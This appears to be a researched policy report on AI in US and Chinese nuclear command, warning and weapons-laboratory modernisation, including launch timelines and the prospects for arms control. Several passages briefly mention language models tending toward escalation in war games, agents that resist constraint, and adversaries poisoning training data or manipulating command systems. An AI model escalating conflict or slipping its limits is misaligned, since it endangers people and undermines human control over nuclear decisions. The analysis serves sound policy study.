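# AI in US and Chinese nuclear weapons modernisation, and the prospects for arms-control limits

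## How a nuclear force is commanded, and where software enters

The United States and China are both modernising their nuclear forces and adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in their militaries, and each wants AI in or near the systems that support those forces. Both governments also say that people must decide on nuclear use, most prominently in a statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024. Whether this commitment rules out a given AI system depends on where the system is used in the chain of command, because the decision itself takes only a few minutes of a longer process.

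Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn, direct and restrain a nuclear force. American planners hold it to what *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as the "always/never" rule. The system must always carry out a president's launch order, whatever the damage around it, and must never let a weapon go off by accident or without that order. US NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

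Outsiders know far less about China's command chain than about the American one. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that in China NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, so the term does not have quite the same meaning in both countries. The stages of the American chain probably have Chinese counterparts, since any force that means to retaliate must detect an attack, judge it and send an order, but nobody can infer how long the Chinese stages take from American timings.

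### The six stages

The chain runs through sensing, assessment, advice, decision, transmission of the order, and delivery. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable in minutes for a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer, and the timetable is his expert reconstruction, not an official schedule. Later accounts, including *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), borrow from it, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. In the table, NORAD is the joint US–Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, and STRATCOM is US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations.

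| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts | Minutes after the Russian launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Engine heat, then radar echoes | Missile tracks | Satellites and radars, with their ground crews | 1 (satellites), 10–15 (radars) |
| Assessment | Tracks and other intelligence | A confidence rating: none, medium or high | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM | First rating by 4, confirmation at 10–15 |
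| Advice | The rating and prepared strike plans | A briefing on the threat and the options | STRATCOM's commander and any advisers on the line | 4–10 |
| Decision | The briefing | A chosen option, or a choice to wait | The president | 10–17 |
| Transmission | The choice and an identity code | An encrypted launch order | The Pentagon's command centre | 17–20 |
| Delivery | The order | Weapons in flight | Missile, submarine and bomber crews | 20–27 (silos), 35–40 (submarines) |

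The Russian warheads would begin to land between minutes 27 and 30.

Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket engine and send the data to several command centres at once. Ground radars, with a range of about 3,000 miles, then pick up the missiles in mid-flight. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

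Assessment means judging from the signals whether an attack is under way. US practice calls for two independent sources that use different physics, such as infrared and radar. But in Blair's timetable the warning teams must give their first rating at minute four, and radar may not confirm an attack until minute fifteen. A president could therefore be weighing strike options before the second kind of evidence arrives.

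Most of the advice is prepared before a crisis. Planners pick targets and match weapons to them, lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict, and the results go into a "black book" of options that stays near the president. STRATCOM can also draw up a new option on request, though people with planning experience told Knight-Boyle that there would be time to plan only small strikes. Other senior advisers join the call if they can, but Blair wrote that in exercises and real alerts, some failed to get on the line in time.

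The president alone decides whether to launch. Neither Congress nor the military has to agree, and neither can overrule the order, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair puts it at seven minutes, analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service at fewer than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) at two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because they assume different amounts of time for ruling out a false alarm.

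The order goes out quickly. The president proves who he is with a code on a card, and the Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into a message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Nobody can call the order back once it is sent. Mistakes happen at this stage even without AI. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

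Carrying out a launch order still involves many people. Two-officer ICBM crews compare the order with codes from their safes before launching, and a submarine launch reportedly requires four people. American missiles would strike Russia 50 to 60 minutes after the Russian launch, and bombers based in the United States would begin their attacks some hours later.

This timetable is too slow for an attack from a submarine close to the American coast, whose missiles might arrive in about fifteen minutes, half the time of an ICBM, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. Blair allows five minutes from the president's decision to the first silo launch and ten to the last. With warheads due at minute fifteen, the president would have to decide by minute ten for any silo missiles to launch in time, and by minute five for all of them, but the briefing on options starts only at minute nine.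 NTI estimates that launching an ICBM takes only two minutes, which would move the deadline to about minute thirteen, but the president would still have almost no time to deliberate.

Many nuclear decisions would allow more time than this. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led much of the Pentagon's early AI work, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders in some scenarios would have days or weeks. His point applies to a regional war that escalates slowly, which may be the more likely path to nuclear use between the United States and China.

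### Launch on warning and second strike

Much of the time pressure comes from silo missiles, because their locations are known and accurate warheads could destroy them on the ground. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before its warheads land. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, cited by the National Security Archive (2019), favoured such a doctrine as the answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The option entered official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

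US officials tend to prefer the phrase "launch under attack", meaning a launch after several independent sensors have confirmed the warning. Su and colleagues find the phrase misleading because the missiles would still leave before any incoming warhead had exploded. "Early warning counterstrike" is another name for much the same posture.

Critics of prompt launch argue that the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within thirty minutes would have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that the president can always wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack, and that having both the prompt and the delayed option strengthens deterrence. Much of this disagreement is about how a person would behave in those few minutes, and there is little evidence about that.

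A state can wait more safely if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide this capability as long as the attacker cannot find them. The opposing idea, counterforce, is to attack an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system.

Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says in the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI* that the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying a mobile launcher in a forest if its intelligence is slightly out of date. A conventional weapon already loitering nearby, with better tracking, might destroy the launcher instead, which Vaddi says could one day allow a smaller nuclear arsenal. But the launcher's owner would see this capability as a threat to its retaliatory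 force, and Su and colleagues list launch on warning among the ways a state might respond.

Dual-capable systems, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, make assessment even harder because radar cannot show which kind an incoming missile is carrying. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He is an interested party, but Su and colleagues reasonably take his claim as a sign of why Pakistan might want faster, more automated assessment. The United States and China are farther apart and would usually have more time, though American bases in the Asia-Pacific would have less time than the American mainland.

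### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody authorises the action or watches with the power to stop it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the American wording to a 2012 Pentagon definition, which concerned how weapons select and engage targets.

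That origin makes the definition hard to apply here, because it describes one weapon and a nuclear chain has six stages. A person can be in the loop at one stage and absent from another. Satellites already send detections to the warning teams without human approval, and few people object. At the other end of the chain, in a hypothetical case Vaddi gave ChinaTalk, a president approves a strike option, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and hit their targets with no further approval. The president would make the decision, but software would make many of the choices that followed from it. Vaddi added that no US nuclear delivery system works this way now.

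Governments have not settled which of these arrangements "human control" requires. In its rules for autonomous weapons in general, the Pentagon asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It avoids "in the loop" partly because the phrase suggests that a person steers a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is seldom possible.

### Three kinds of software

The term "AI" covers systems that differ in ways that matter for nuclear command. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military systems, argues for judging each system individually. For a nuclear force, the useful distinction is between systems that follow fixed rules, systems trained to recognise patterns, and large language models with the agents built on them.

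Fixed-rule software carries out instructions that programmers wrote in advance, for example to raise an alarm when a sensor reading passes a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) dates automation and AI in nuclear operations back decades. Fixed-rule software can fail when it receives an input that the programmers did not foresee. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system wrongly indicated incoming American ICBMs, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Fixed-rule software is used in sensing, assessment and transmission. The Soviet Union also used it close to the launch decision in Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership.

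Trained pattern recognition works from examples instead of written rules. A developer supplies many labelled images of missile launchers, and the resulting model picks out launchers in new images. The main proposals would use such models in sensing and assessment, where they could sift satellite and radar data faster than analysts can. Others would use them for target selection at the advice stage and guidance at delivery. A model can falsely detect an attack or miss a real one. There have been few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data to train on, and an adversary might corrupt that data. Operators also cannot easily see why the model produced a given output. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar whom Su and colleagues cite, worries that this opacity would lead officials to doubt the system in an emergency, which would be a problem even when the output was right.

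Large language models generate text, including analysis and recommendations, from patterns in very large bodies of writing. Agents are usually language models that can use tools and take a series of steps without a person approving each one. Most proposals for using these systems concern assessment and advice. Vaddi suggested to ChinaTalk that a leading model inside NC3 might combine intelligence reports faster than people can and show planners which targets other strikes had already destroyed.

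In September 2025, Shanahan judged the language models of the time "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models showed the potential to contribute to escalation. Shanahan thinks agents add another difficulty, because it is harder to enforce limits on an agent than to direct it towards a task.

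There is no comparable body of proposals for the decision stage. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that AI has to be "throughout our NC3 complex" but that the choice to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. He was referring to the first use, and he expected people to delegate many decisions once a nuclear war had begun, possibly including some about further use.

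### AI inside NC3 and AI that threatens it

All of these proposals put software in the chain or close to it. AI in conventional and cyber weapons that an opponent could use against the chain poses separate risks, and an agreement that covers one set of risks might not cover the other. For example, a pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions would not limit drones that can find a warning radar on their own.

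Ukraine used AI-guided drones of this kind in 2024 and 2025 in attacks that damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, warning aircraft and strategic bombers, according to Su and colleagues. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a treaty among nuclear powers would not have bound it. Su and colleagues also describe how AI could strengthen cyber operations against NC3 before a launch, and how anti-satellite weapons threaten the satellites that carry warnings and orders. Some of these satellites, such as the American AEHF constellation of hardened communications satellites, also carry conventional traffic. An opponent who attacked AEHF to win a conventional battle would also damage the president's link to the nuclear force.

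Software that only supplies information is hard to classify as inside or outside NC3. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, although his article quotes STRATCOM's commander promising to use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". But he called AI's arrival "all but certain" in intelligence systems, conventional sensors and planning tools next to NC3. A language model's summary of a conventional battle could pass through two or three offices and reach the president's briefing without anyone there knowing that software wrote it.

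## AI in the modernisation of US nuclear forces

The United States is replacing all three legs of its nuclear triad (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers), along with many of the satellites and aircraft that carry warnings and orders. Its commanders want to bring in AI at the same time. Public evidence of AI use is strongest for the laboratories that look after the warheads and for aircraft maintenance. For warning and command, the evidence is mostly speeches and testimony, which show what commanders want more reliably than they show which systems crews already have.

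### The replacement programmes and their cost

The table shows the main programmes, with President Trump's funding request for fiscal year 2027 and the figure for the year before, in billions of dollars.

| Part of the force | In service now | Replacement | 2027 request | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Ohio class | Columbia class | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| Bombers | B-1 and B-2 | B-21 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
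| Land-based missiles | Minuteman III | Sentinel | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Bomber-launched cruise missile | AGM-86B | Long-Range Standoff Weapon | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Warning satellites | Older geosynchronous satellites | Two new geosynchronous satellites | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Communications satellites | AEHF | Evolved Strategic Satellite Communications | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Airborne command post | E-4B | Survivable Airborne Operations Center | 2.2 | 1.8 |
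| Radio link to submarines | E-6B | E-130J | 1.9 | 1.2 |

A hearing transcript from U.S. Strategic Command (March 2025) confirms which submarine, bomber and land-based missile each new one replaces. The dollar figures come from Liang (2026), *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. The 2027 figures are requests, which Congress can change, while the earlier figures for Columbia, the B-21, Sentinel and the cruise missile are money Congress had already approved. In total, the Pentagon requested $71.4 billion for nuclear weapons and delivery systems in 2027, 15 percent more than it requested a year earlier. The Department of Energy pays for the warheads separately.

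The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that operating and modernising the whole force will cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. The office's estimate two years earlier was $756 billion. The new total includes $79 billion to modernise nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and early warning, and $129 billion for the cost overruns that such programmes have usually had.

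The total may still be too low. It leaves out an 81 percent cost overrun on Sentinel, as Landay reported for Reuters. It is also based on plans from March 2024, and the Navy has since raised its estimate for building twelve Columbia submarines from $126.4 billion to $146.4 billion. The allowance for overruns may cover some of these added costs.

The published totals do not show how much the United States spends on AI for its nuclear forces. Liang's breakdown of the 2027 request has no separate sum for AI in NC3. The request includes large sums for military AI in general, but they are in a $350 billion portion that depends on a special budget bill and adds only small amounts for nuclear weapons.

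### What Strategic Command wants

General Anthony Cotton, who took over STRATCOM in December 2022, argued for AI at a defence intelligence conference in Omaha on 28 October 2024. He said STRATCOM was exploring every available technology that could help modernise NC3, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. His reasons included growing threats, a flood of sensor data and worries about cybersecurity. He said AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions.

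Most of Cotton's remarks concerned possibilities, but 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* quotes him as saying that "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" were already in development for leaders who face complex situations with little time. The quotation does not identify the tools or the stage of the command chain they would serve.

The speech attracted attention, and in November Cotton tried to calm fears that a machine would be put in charge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reported that he mentioned *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a computer called WOPR controls American nuclear weapons, and said that STRATCOM had no WOPR and never would. His assurance rules out machine control, which few people in the debate had proposed, but leaves open how much AI tools might shape a commander's advice.

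In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025, Cotton said that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". To do this, it still needed advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification and data scientists who knew AI. He thought digital engineering, in which designers build and test a detailed computer model of a system before building the system itself, could help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He also repeated the existing policy of keeping a human in the loop. Saalman (2026) quotes the passage in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

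If "nuclear systems architecture" means NC3 itself, the testimony is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's remark, six months later, that he saw no evidence of any state intending this. But the phrase could also cover the planning and intelligence networks around NC3. The two men's accounts are more consistent about the situation in 2025, since a commander who is still asking for the staff and computers has probably not fielded much AI.

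The promise in Cotton's testimony to "accelerate" decisions is ambiguous. Software that shortens the assessment of an attack or the preparation of a briefing would give the president more minutes to think, unless commanders came to expect a faster answer because the briefing arrived sooner. The outcome would depend more on procedures than on software.

Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in 2025 and has continued to push for data and AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). At STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, he described AI and autonomous systems as part of the same effort as the new triad and NC3, Salem reported in *STRATCOM*.

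Correll gave more detail in August 2026, at the same intelligence conference where Cotton had spoken two years earlier. He said the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. He wanted AI to detect signs of change before a human analyst could, and decision-support and wargaming tools to model missions quickly. He said AI would not replace people in key decisions. He also said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technologies to use.

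In the same speech, Correll warned that rivals could use AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks" (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026). Any time an American commander gained by using AI could therefore do no more than offset the time lost to an opponent's AI.

The policy behind these statements has become less certain. The commitment to a human in the loop comes from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy. The Trump administration did not issue a review in 2025. Cotton repeated the commitment in his testimony two months into Trump's second term, and Saalman, writing in February 2026, found that the administration had not explicitly withdrawn it.

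In March 2026 Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that the administration's National Defense Strategy fell short on nuclear threats, according to Defense One's *National Defense Strategy 'falls short' on nuclear, space threat* (2026). The administration has also loosened rules on AI generally. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety. This did not affect NC3, but it removed measures meant to reduce the risk of people misusing AI to make nuclear and other weapons. It also shows that the administration tends to favour speed over caution when the two conflict.

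### Reported uses outside the laboratories

Officials often describe AI projects in the present tense whether or not the systems are in use. For each entry, the table below gives the furthest stage that public evidence supports. "Fielded" means in regular use, "tested" means that a trial has taken place, "funded" means that someone is paying for development, and "proposed" means that the use has been suggested by an official or in an official document.

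| Function | Reported use | Stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and data fusion | Early signs of attack; combined satellite and intelligence data | Proposed | STRATCOM speeches |
| Planning and advice | Decision-support tools for leaders | Funded | Cotton's statement that development is under way |
| Network defence | Protection of NC3 from intrusion | Proposed | STRATCOM speech; funded pilots elsewhere in the Pentagon |
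| Transmission of orders | Help in getting messages through | Proposed | Air Force and Space Force officials |
| Bomber maintenance | Drone inspection of the B-52H | Tested, possibly fielded | Air Force news report |
| Fighter maintenance | Prediction of F-35 faults | Funded | Contractor's account |

Correll wants to combine data from space-based sensors with other intelligence, a process called data fusion, to detect threats sooner. This could partly address the problem in Blair's timetable, where the first warning rating comes before radar can confirm an attack. At minute four, software can compare an infrared detection with other intelligence, but there is no radar track yet to include.

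The best-documented AI projects for planning and advice serve the whole military. Saalman reports that in December 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced four pilots of advanced generative AI to spread such tools across 15 kinds of work, including command and control, decision support and cybersecurity. By 2026 the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had nearly two million users, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Those users probably include people whose work contributes to nuclear planning, though no public evidence shows how they use it. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

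Pattern recognition is well suited to network defence, since a model can learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Correll says that adversaries try to compromise the hardware, software and firmware on which American commanders depend. Yet Saalman's survey of US systems lists no AI tool that currently defends an NC3 network. A defensive model would also give intruders more software to attack, and Cotton, though enthusiastic about AI, warned that opponents might manipulate NC3.

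Air Force and Space Force officials have also suggested that AI could help launch orders reach the crews, according to TWZ's *How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. Saalman adds that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which manages much of this equipment, names several systems with potential for AI, including a very-low-frequency radio receiver, terminals for bomber crews and the president's voice conferencing system. Saalman's summary lists these among areas where AI "may have been" introduced already, but the detailed account supports only potential. A modest use of AI in transmission might be to reroute an order when an enemy jams a satellite link, without changing the order's content.

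AI is further along in maintenance. Air Force units have used drones from Skydio and Near Earth Autonomy to scan the surface of B-52H bombers, which makes inspections quicker and safer. The F-35 program office has chosen C3 AI software to predict which aircraft will need maintenance. One version of the F-35 can carry nuclear bombs, but the software serves the whole fleet. A wrong prediction usually leads to a wasted inspection or a grounded aircraft. Mechanics find the error fairly soon, so developers get a steady supply of corrections.

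Some items that surveys list as AI are weaker evidence of its use in nuclear modernisation. Saalman includes a transportable unit for B-52 bases that combines a 5G network, cloud computing and a satellite link, and is hardened against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. This unit is communications equipment, though it could run AI programs. Among current missiles, the submarine-launched Trident II corrects its course in flight by sighting stars, and the Minuteman III steers by sensing its own motion. Although both are highly automated, Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in Trident II and no ability to learn or adapt in Minuteman III.

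The Air Force has also flown an experimental drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, under AI control, and has flown it in formation with an F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. Engineers are modifying F-16s so that software can fly them while a pilot on board watches and can take over, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". Saalman sees potential for such systems in future nuclear missions. But the tests concern air combat, and they do not contradict Vaddi's statement that no US nuclear delivery system chooses and strikes targets autonomously.

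### The weapons laboratories

The clearest official plan for AI is the *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023*, released in March 2024 by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that designs, builds and maintains American warheads. Saalman describes four uses.

The NNSA wants to speed up the design and production of warheads and their parts. This includes finding new materials and simulating how they behave at scales from nanometres up to the grains and defects that determine how a finished part performs. Chemists can use a model trained on known materials to choose which untried ones to make and measure.

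The strategy's second use is to explore more designs. A full physics simulation takes a lot of computer time, so a common shortcut is to train a model on the results of many earlier simulations to estimate new ones quickly. Designers can then screen many variants for cost, reliability, lifetime and ease of manufacture, and run the full simulation only on the promising ones. The model's estimates are least reliable for designs unlike any in its training data, which may be the designs of most interest.

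AI would also help with manufacturing and certification, the formal process of establishing that a weapon meets its requirements. Inspectors and test engineers measure real parts, and software compares the results with simulations of how the parts should behave. The last use is maintaining the existing stockpile. The laboratories inspect ageing warheads for deterioration, and a model that finds patterns across years of inspections could show where to look next.

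The Department of Energy says that AI already supports modelling and simulation for the stockpile, as well as efforts to detect illicit nuclear activity abroad. STRATCOM's commanders have not said that AI is already used in launch advice. The department is describing its own programme, however, and does not show how much the results have improved.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a wider programme to speed up scientific research with AI, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The NNSA announced its first steps a week later. The programme's subjects include advanced manufacturing, critical materials, fission and fusion energy, and semiconductors. None of these is specific to warheads, but better methods for materials and manufacturing would also help warhead production, and the NNSA's part in the mission gives it a way to use them.

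Commercial language models have also reached the national laboratories. Under a partnership OpenAI announced in January 2025, up to 15,000 researchers there were to get its newest models, which then included the o1 series. OpenAI and Microsoft also planned to install a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI said the nuclear part of the work would aim to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons, with help from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. Saalman takes these details from a press report of the announcement. The figure of 15,000 is an upper limit on access and does not measure how many scientists use the models or how many of them work on weapons.

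The laboratories also study the dangers of AI. In an October 2024 memorandum, the White House directed the NNSA to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The following month, ten Department of Energy laboratories joined a government task force on such testing. This work concerns what outsiders might do with a commercial model, and would not show whether the same model gives sound advice to a STRATCOM planner.

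Shanahan counts warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery among the uses where AI may add clear value at little risk. The main reason is that there is time to catch mistakes. A design team can spend months checking a surprising result, run the full simulation, make the part and test it. If the model was wrong, the error wastes money and causes delay. A president who receives a warning of attack has only minutes, and can test the warning only by waiting.

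The available data differ just as much. US laboratories have records from explosive nuclear tests, which the country stopped in 1992, and can produce new simulations and measurements whenever they need them. There are no data from a real nuclear attack on the United States, and researchers cannot generate any.

An AI error in laboratory work that slipped through certification could affect every warhead of the same type and go undetected for years. By speeding up design, AI could also make new kinds of warhead cheaper to develop, which an opponent would notice. A promise to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not address either the risk to the arsenal's reliability or the risk of fuelling the arms race.

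### Why NC3 is slow to adopt AI

The US government has achieved little with AI in NC3, in contrast to its laboratories, partly because NC3 hardware is old. NC3 developed over decades as separate systems, and the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, by Shanahan's count. A trained model needs modern processors and a steady supply of data in a usable format. To add one to an older system, engineers must usually connect that system to newer computers, and every new connection gives an intruder another way in.

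Replacing the old systems will ease this problem slowly. The Navy expects its first Columbia-class submarine by the end of 2028. In spring 2026, Sentinel still lacked Milestone B approval, which the Air Force hoped to get by the end of the year. Until many of the new systems are in service, the old ones have to keep working, and engineers will be reluctant to change them.

Certification is probably the harder obstacle. Equipment for nuclear operations has to satisfy the "always/never" rule, so the people who approve it want strong evidence of how it will behave in every foreseeable condition. They can check each instruction in fixed-rule software against a written requirement, but a trained model has no such list of instructions. Testers can measure the model's accuracy on a set of examples, but a good score does not establish what it will do with an input unlike any of them. Retraining the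 model on new data may also change how it handles other inputs, so it has to be tested again.

Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory are developing a model for particle accelerators that updates itself continuously from live measurements. The laboratories can tolerate a model that keeps changing, but in a warning system this would be a serious drawback, because the model in use would differ from the one that testers approved.

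Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. If so, better engineering can reduce them but cannot make a model meet the standard of certainty that nuclear operations have traditionally required. Lin accepts that AI can make maintenance and operational planning more efficient, and proposes that states weigh the benefits of each use against its drawbacks while keeping meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. On this view, certifiers would decide whether a particular use is worth the remaining risk instead of whether a model is safe.

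Testing the parts separately also does not show how they will work together. A warning model and a planning model could each pass their tests, but the planning model could still mishandle an unusual output from the warning model. Shanahan points out that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games necessary but insufficient.

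Scarce data are a further difficulty. Developers of warning software have no real attacks to learn from, and more funding cannot change that, so they must rely on missile tests, exercises and simulations. A model trained on simulations learns the assumptions of the people who wrote them, including their guesses about how an enemy would behave.

Other data exist but are hard to access. Correll complained in 2026 that intelligence data often stay inside individual agencies and commands, and he called for warning systems that share data across classification levels. Cotton had asked Congress for computing platforms at several classification levels for much the same reason. Money and new rules could fix this, though pooling secret data would create a more valuable target for spies.

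There is also a shortage of people who understand both AI and nuclear policy. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he could not hold his own in a technical conversation about what AI can do for nuclear policy, and thought many of his colleagues couldn't either. He recalled that nuclear officials had at first wondered why they should discuss AI when their main modernisation programmes were late and over budget.

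None of these obstacles is a legal limit, and some will shrink. New satellites and aircraft will replace much of the old hardware, and the Pentagon can hire data scientists. Shanahan expects AI to enter NC3 systems over the next decade if the present course continues. Certification and the lack of real attack data will be harder to overcome. Commanders who believe the first country to master AI will gain an "existential advantage" may be tempted to lower the standard of proof.

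## AI in the modernisation of Chinese nuclear forces

China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. It is also building the satellites, radars and silos it would need to launch missiles before an incoming attack lands. Software that judges warnings quickly would be useful in such a force, but there is almost no public evidence that China already uses AI in its nuclear command chain. Researchers know more about its use in related fields, such as satellite imagery and weapons research, and infer much of the rest.

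### The build-up, by American count

China has never disclosed how many nuclear weapons it has, so nearly all the figures are American. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate the stockpile at about 620 warheads. They work for the Federation of American Scientists, a private body, and combine official statements, commercial satellite images and conversations with officials. The US government's estimates come from the Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (December 2025).

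| | Private estimate, July 2026 | US government estimate, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | About 620 | Low 600s through 2024 |
| Warheads by 2030 | Over 1,000 is feasible but uncertain | Over 1,000 |
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 475 | 550, with 400 missiles |
| Loaded silos in the three new fields | No widespread loading visible | Probably more than 100 |
| Launchers for the DF-26 regional missile | About 300 | 300, with 550 missiles |

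The two warhead totals are not independent, because Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They therefore assume that China has made many warheads for missiles it has not finished deploying.

The forecast that China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030 is less certain. The Pentagon reports that production has slowed from its earlier pace, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) puts at about 100 warheads a year. China could still reach 1,000 by the end of 2030 if it added roughly 65 a year from the end of 2024. But Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 to produce its forecast. American forecasts have been too high before. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted a little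 over 200.

The Pentagon earlier forecast that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but its last three reports omit that figure. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) explains that the newest report is shorter and concentrates on new information, so the omission there may mean little. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

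China is building about 350 missile silos, the most visible part of its nuclear expansion. Three desert fields at Yumen, Hami and Yulin have 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, and the other 30 are for the older liquid-fuel DF-5. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading of missiles at the three fields in images from several commercial satellite companies, though loading could have happened between images. They did see covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen in spring 2024, which would fit American intelligence reports that corruption had left China with faulty silo lids.

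China has six Type 094 ballistic-missile submarines and is building more, with a new class, the Type 096, to follow. On 6 July 2026 one of its submarines fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first test of the JL-2 at its full range. The JL-2 could reach Alaska, Hawaii and Guam from waters near China, but not the continental United States. The Pentagon believes that the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced every deployed JL-2. If so, the launch gave a crew practice in launch procedures but did not test the missile that the submarines now carry.

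China has also given some of its H-6N bombers a nuclear role. The Pentagon thinks the bombers' air-launched ballistic missile would suit a low-yield nuclear warhead, while Kristensen and colleagues say only that the missile might be nuclear-capable.

The DF-26 can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and according to some sources its crews can switch quickly between them. Its range of about 4,000 kilometres is enough to hit Guam. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the force has about 100 nuclear warheads, so most launchers probably have conventional missions. An American analyst, or an American model trained to recognise launchers, could identify a DF-26 correctly and still be unable to determine whether it was being prepared for a nuclear or a conventional attack.

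### Who gives the order

In an April 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, China describes its nuclear command as "highly centralized" under the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi Jinping that runs the armed forces. It says its nuclear forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert in peacetime. The commission raises the alert if the country comes under nuclear threat, and the forces strike back if it suffers a nuclear attack. This brief description gives no timings and does not explain how the commission would reach a decision.

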